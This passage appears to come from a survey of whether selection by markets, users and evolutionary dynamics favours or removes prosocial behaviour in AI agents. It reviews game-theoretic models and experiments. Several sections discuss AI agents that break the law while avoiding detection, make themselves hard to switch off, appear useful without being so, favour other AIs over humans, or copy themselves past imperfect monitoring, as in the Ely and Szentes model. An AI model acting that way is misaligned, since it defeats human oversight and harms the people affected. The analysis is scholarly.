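Herold and Kuzmics found that, when agents can see each other's types almost perfectly, there are preferences that no newcomer can displace. These preferences are discriminating, meaning that they depend on the partner's type as well as on the outcome. In their main proof, agents with such preferences behave in some agreed way with their own type and try to minimise the payoff of agents of any other type.

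In the donation game, agents of this kind could cooperate with each other, earning 2, and defect against all others. A newcomer can't earn more than 0 from them, whether it is committed to one action, uses a secret handshake or cooperates with everybody. Unconditional cooperators can't spread unnoticed, because residents defect against every other type, however it behaves.

Under what Herold and Kuzmics call strong stability, the residents earn strictly more than every newcomer in every possible equilibrium after any sufficiently small group of newcomers enters. An altruism weight cannot achieve this, because a newcomer can always act exactly like the residents and earn the same.

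A mimic can still invade the population if residents mistake it for one of their own. In the donation game, residents that cooperate by default need to recognise a newcomer as an outsider in more than a third of encounters, the same requirement as for inequity-averse agents. They don't need to know exactly what kind of agent it is. But knowing which developer made an agent would not be enough to identify it as an outsider if customers could retrain it.

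Discrimination can stabilise bad outcomes as easily as good ones. Residents who cooperate with each other only one time in ten earn 0.2 each, but they could still keep out a much more cooperative newcomer by always defecting against it. Herold and Kuzmics show that discriminating preferences can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives agents more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile partner. Their result therefore does not predict that prosocial behaviour will evolve.

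These agents are also prosocial only towards their own type. Suppose two developers each release agents that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, and the first developer's agents make up 60% of the population. The first developer's agents earn an average payoff of 1.2 and the second developer's earn 0.8, so the first type spreads until the second disappears. The two types never cooperate with each other, although both developers set out to build cooperative agents.

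### Why a fixed weight is fragile

The altruism weight that can survive depends on the game, who meets whom, and what agents can see. A developer who fixes the weight in advance is relying on none of these changing much.

Changing the game alone can let selfish newcomers in. In the effort game with k = 0.5, visible residents with w = 1/3 keep them out. If the same residents play the market game with k = −1, they earn 0.12 from each other, while a visible selfish newcomer earns 0.141. The newcomer sells more because the altruists sell less. Wang and colleagues also found that different reward terms evolved in *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, although the agents and the learning method were the same.

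*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that even when agents can choose their partners, neither selfish agents nor agents that value both players' payoffs equally are sure to prevail in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in an outcome with low payoffs for both players. Agents with a fixed mix of the two preferences, meaning an altruism weight between 0 and 1, can fail in the same way.

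Movement between groups can change which agents are matched with each other. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) finds that migration between generations determines whether selfish or other-regarding preferences evolve. If newcomers arrive from many sources and mix freely, assortment falls, and so does the prosocial weight that can survive.

Newcomers can also change the conditions that the weight depends on. Committed agents reduce how much partners respond to altruism, and mimics make it harder to tell who is altruistic. Selection might eventually favour a different weight, but an agent with a fixed weight keeps acting on the old one. An adjustable reward can respond to some of these changes, though McAvoy and colleagues had theirs compete only with selfish learning.

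## Do users and markets select for or against prosocial AI agents?

Users and markets can select for or against prosocial AI agents. People tend to keep agents that serve them well, but an agent can serve its user well by exploiting other people. An agent that can only cooperate may still attract users, because others who see the restriction have a reason to cooperate too. In the main model of this effect, though, selfish people exploit those users, and demand for the agent eventually disappears. Agents that cooperate only with cooperators have better prospects.

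### What counts as fitness for a commercial agent

So far, fitness has usually meant an agent's own extrinsic reward. A commercial AI agent spreads when people adopt it, run more copies of it, or retrain it to make the next version. Its fitness therefore depends on what those people select for, which could be profit, convenience or good behaviour.

Suppose each user sends an agent to play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and keeps the points it earns. A user who cares only about money would replace a cooperative agent with a selfish one and gain a point per encounter. Such users select the same agents that selection on the agents' own payoffs would. But a user who values a stranger's point at more than a third of their own would keep the cooperative agent, and so would a selfish user who faced an expected fine of more than one point for each defection.

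An agent can be prosocial towards its user but not towards anyone else. Users have an obvious reason to want an agent that is honest with them and careful with their money. Whether they want it to treat strangers well depends on their own values, the law and how those strangers respond.

### The argument that competition removes constraints

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour AI agents with few moral constraints. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate those that succeed.

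One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law when that is profitable. Hendrycks expects such agents to do better in general, which would lead rivals to copy them. Users may also favour agents that only appear useful, or that are hard to switch off because daily operations depend on them.

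Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread itself at others' expense, whatever its training rewarded. An agent with a high altruism weight could be selfish in this sense if it made itself hard to replace. A learner trained only on its own reward might do nothing to spread itself, in which case it would not be selfish by this definition.

Hendrycks also doubts that the usual biological routes to cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer AIs in return. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another, since they are more closely related to each other than to humans. Group selection would favour all-AI groups once humans no longer added anything. But Hendrycks accepts that AIs may benefit from cooperating with each other, so his argument does not imply that prosocial behaviour between agents will disappear.

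An agent with more options does better if nobody reacts to the options it has. This can fail if others see a constraint and respond to it, as partners responded to visible altruism in Bester and Güth's effort game. A contributor to *AI and Evolution*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees some merit in the argument that more options help, but suggests that it may underrate group selection.

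### Are developers more like breeders?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that AI development meets only the minimal definition of natural selection. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, organisms inherit traits from a few parents, and those traits change in small steps over generations. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly foresee what a change will do.

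Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for docility and against aggression, and developers could do the same even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

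Domestication is a good reason to doubt that competition will make AI agents turn on their users, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Breeders have produced guard dogs, which obey their owners and threaten strangers. In a social dilemma between users, each user earns more if their own agent defects, so selection by users could produce agents that make the group worse off. Like breeders, users also need to see the trait they are selecting for.

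### Machines that build their own successors

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how small gaps in what buyers can see could defeat selection by profit-seeking firms. In the model, machines produce consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine runs a copy of its builder's software. An efficient machine builds exactly one replacement for itself and otherwise makes consumer goods. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets but cannot change its software.

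If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the price of machines that build too many copies of themselves can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to give those machines enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the ones that build extra copies spread until people get nothing.

Ely and Szentes's main result covers the cases in between, where buyers see an imprecise signal of how many copies a machine's builder made. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever the signal is too high to come from an efficient machine, a machine that makes h copies multiplies its line each generation by

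h · (probability that the signal looks normal)

For example, suppose the signal can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies on average looks normal 99.5% of the time, so its lineage grows by about 0.5% per generation. A machine that makes 1.05 copies looks normal only 87.5% of the time, so its lineage shrinks.

Even with better signals, a machine with a smaller excess still gets through. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers can observe machines perfectly, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines. More accurate signals do give people much longer to react. At the growth rate this calculation guarantees, rare over-copiers would double in about 140 generations with errors of up to 0.1, but in about 14,000 with errors of up to 0.01.

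The proof also relies on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies. If they destroyed every machine they caught, its line would shrink by about 4% per generation.

This partly answers Boudry and Friederich, because people in the model still control the electricity and choose machines for profit. But the machines also write their own software into their successors. A firm could stop small excesses from building up by reinstalling a trusted original version of the software in each new machine.

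### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), Ao and Wu study whether people would keep choosing an AI that cannot defect. Randomly paired people play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's side gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6 and prefer it to exploiting a cooperator for 5. Nobody can see which type the other person is. If a conditional cooperator expects cooperation with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), so cooperating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. Since selfish people always defect, cooperation without further help requires conditional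 cooperators to make up at least half the population. If they make up less, everyone defects and earns 1.

Ao and Wu then let each person choose between an unconstrained AI and a "moral AI" that can only cooperate. Both are free, and each person sees which AI the other chose before acting. Conditional cooperators who see the moral AI know that it will cooperate, so they cooperate too. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, the first person to adopt the moral AI gets an average payoff of 6x instead of 1. Adoption therefore begins when x is above 1/6.

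Between 1/6 and 1/2, some conditional cooperators adopt the constrained AI, while others keep the unconstrained one and cooperate when they meet an adopter. Selfish people never adopt it, because they would give up the chance to defect. Ao and Wu's formulas give these results:

| Share of conditional cooperators | Proportion of them using the constrained AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
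|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the constrained AI raises everyone's earnings above 1, the level without it. But selfish people gain more, because they can exploit its users. If people with higher earnings have more influence on the next generation's preferences, conditional cooperators become rarer. Under the replicator equation, they fall from 40% of the population to 20% in about 2.3 units of time. Their share then approaches 1/6 as demand for the constrained AI falls to zero, which is why Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating.

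If conditional cooperators start as between 1/6 and 1/2 of the population, their share ends up smaller than it would without the constrained AI. Without it, they would have defected like everyone else and earned the same, so selection would not have changed their share.

This resembles Hendrycks's conclusion but has a different cause. The constraint attracts users at first because it makes others willing to cooperate with them, but demand then disappears because people's preferences change. Neither AI has a reward function or learns anything, so the model doesn't show that selection removes prosocial reward terms from AI agents.

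The result also depends on people having only two kinds of AI to choose from. Suppose a developer offered a third kind, which cooperates with any AI bound by the same rule and defects against all others. Its user would earn 3 with another such user and 1 with anyone using an unconstrained AI. Even a selfish person would want it once others had it. If everyone adopted it, both types of people would earn 3, and selection against conditional cooperators would stop. Human preferences probably change more slowly than AI products do, so developers might have time to introduce this third kind.

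Each AI would need to check the other's rule, and current standards do not guarantee that it can. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, which requires an agent to provide a card describing its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify how the agent is constrained.

### Hidden, leaky and avoidable constraints

Ao and Wu test what happens when people see each other's choice of AI only some of the time. If they see it in half of all encounters, the share of conditional cooperators at which adoption stops rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Adopters still get exploited when nobody sees the constraint, but they no longer gain a partner's cooperation from it. Demand therefore ends sooner, which leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. (With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's result applies if people see the choice more than a third of the time.)

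Selection against conditional cooperators goes further when the constraint sometimes fails than when it is perfect. If users can defect in 10% of encounters, other conditional cooperators still trust the constraint enough to cooperate, and users sometimes avoid being exploited. This makes the AI slightly more attractive, so adoption continues until conditional cooperators make up about 15.5% of the population.

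Allowing people to refuse an interaction can protect conditional cooperators, but doesn't always. Suppose both sides get 0.5 if either refuses, and neither can look for a new partner. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3, and selection stops.

In another equilibrium, only conditional cooperators use the constrained AI, and they refuse to deal with everyone else. If they make up 10% of the population, they earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95. Conditional cooperators avoid exploitation but earn less because they get 0.5 each time they turn away a selfish person, while two selfish people who defect against each other get 1 each. Ao and Wu's model does not determine which equilibrium people would reach.

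### Helping everyone or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI that play a prisoner's dilemma with humans. A Samaritan AI always cooperates, while a Discriminatory AI cooperates only with cooperators. The AI agents never change strategy, but humans sometimes copy other players, and are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.

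In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Samaritan AI helps cooperators and defectors equally, so cooperators still earn one point less than defectors. Discriminatory AI gives 3 points only to cooperators. If a fraction a of the population is Discriminatory AI, cooperating changes a human's average payoff by 3a − 1, so humans do better by cooperating when a is above 1/3. Assortment has the same threshold because a Discriminatory AI always matches the human's action.

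Samaritan AI works in a different way, by setting an example. Humans who copy without much regard for payoffs will often copy a Samaritan even though defectors earn more. In a very large population, Booker and colleagues' equations imply the following long-run levels of human cooperation:

| Chance of copying someone who earns 1 point more | 10% Samaritan | 10% Discriminatory | 40% Samaritan | 40% Discriminatory |
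|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 73% | 6% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 99% | Under 1% | 0% | Under 1% | 100% |

Booker and colleagues' calculations for a population of 100 humans show the same general pattern. Samaritan AI does better when payoffs have little influence on whom people copy, and Discriminatory AI does better when that influence is strong. In simulations on a grid and on networks with a few highly connected members, Samaritan AI again worked well only when payoffs had little influence.

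The main model assumes that Discriminatory AI always recognises what a human is about to do. If it were right only 90% of the time, it would have to make up about 42% of the population, instead of 33%, to make cooperation profitable.

These results show how AI agents could affect people, but not whether the agents would survive. If 40% of the population were Samaritans and every human defected, each Samaritan would earn 0.2 on average and each human 1.2. An owner who judged a Samaritan by its earnings would soon replace it, so Samaritans would persist only if someone kept supplying them despite their low earnings.

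Ao and Wu contrast their model with a later study by Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) of the same two kinds of AI. In that study, AI agents are extra players that people interact with, while in Ao and Wu's model they act on people's behalf.

### How people treat cooperative agents

Experiments with people also suggest that unconditional cooperation is a risky policy for an AI agent. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States, who played a one-shot trust game or prisoner's dilemma with a human or an AI. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike. A cooperative agent that does well in one country could therefore do badly in another.

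In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with LLM agents and could talk with them beforehand. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as much as they do with other people, even though these agents occasionally broke promises. A company that kept the agents people cooperated with most would therefore choose fair agents over purely cooperative ones. But the researchers did not copy agents according to their earnings, so the experiment does not show which persona would spread.

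Users may also want their own agents to behave badly. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine general goals or training examples instead of telling it exactly what to do. Machine agents also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human agents did. A developer that refused such requests might lose some of these users to a competitor.

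### Can prompts stand in for reward terms?

Language-model agents make it easier to study how behaviour spreads, because a researcher can give each agent a disposition in words and pass successful strategies on to others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, drawing on research about reputation, punishment and human culture. As with Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks, such an experiment is weak evidence that prosocial behaviour survives among selfish agents if it copies whole groups according to their total earnings.

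Repeated contact with the same neighbours may not be enough to keep AI agents cooperating. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* had agents on a ring play a prisoner's dilemma with their nearest neighbours, and found that cooperation did not become stable. In evolutionary models, fixed neighbours protect altruists partly because agents copy those near them, which groups altruists together. Agents that don't copy others do not get this benefit.

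A prompt can make an agent behave as if it had a prosocial reward term, but it doesn't set an exact altruism weight. An agent with weight w cooperates in the donation game until c/b reaches w, while an instruction to care about others sets no definite threshold. A researcher could estimate the prompted agent's weight by keeping b at 3 and raising c until the agent stopped cooperating. If it stopped at c = 1.5, its weight in that game would be about 0.5. The prompt would be a good substitute for a reward term if this estimate stayed about the same across games and wordings.

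Agents trained to be altruistic and agents prompted to be altruistic may respond differently to repeated exploitation. Training keeps reinforcing an altruist's cooperation even against a defector. A prompt adds no reward, so a prompted agent's response to a long series of defections depends on what the underlying model has already learned.

The selfish rivals in a prompt experiment may also be too weak. A language model told to act selfishly has probably been trained by its developer to be helpful, and it may never discover the most profitable way to exploit its partners. Prompted cooperators could therefore do as well as prompted selfish agents but still lose to selfish learners, which are trained only to maximise their own earnings.

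Prompts are a better model than reward terms of how users change agents after release. A user can rewrite a prompt in minutes, whereas changing a reward term requires retraining, so a prompted disposition is easier to remove. Some developers limit such changes. As Ao and Wu note, OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules that users cannot override, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines fixed constraints with adjustable behaviour. Users can still switch to a developer that doesn't impose such limits.
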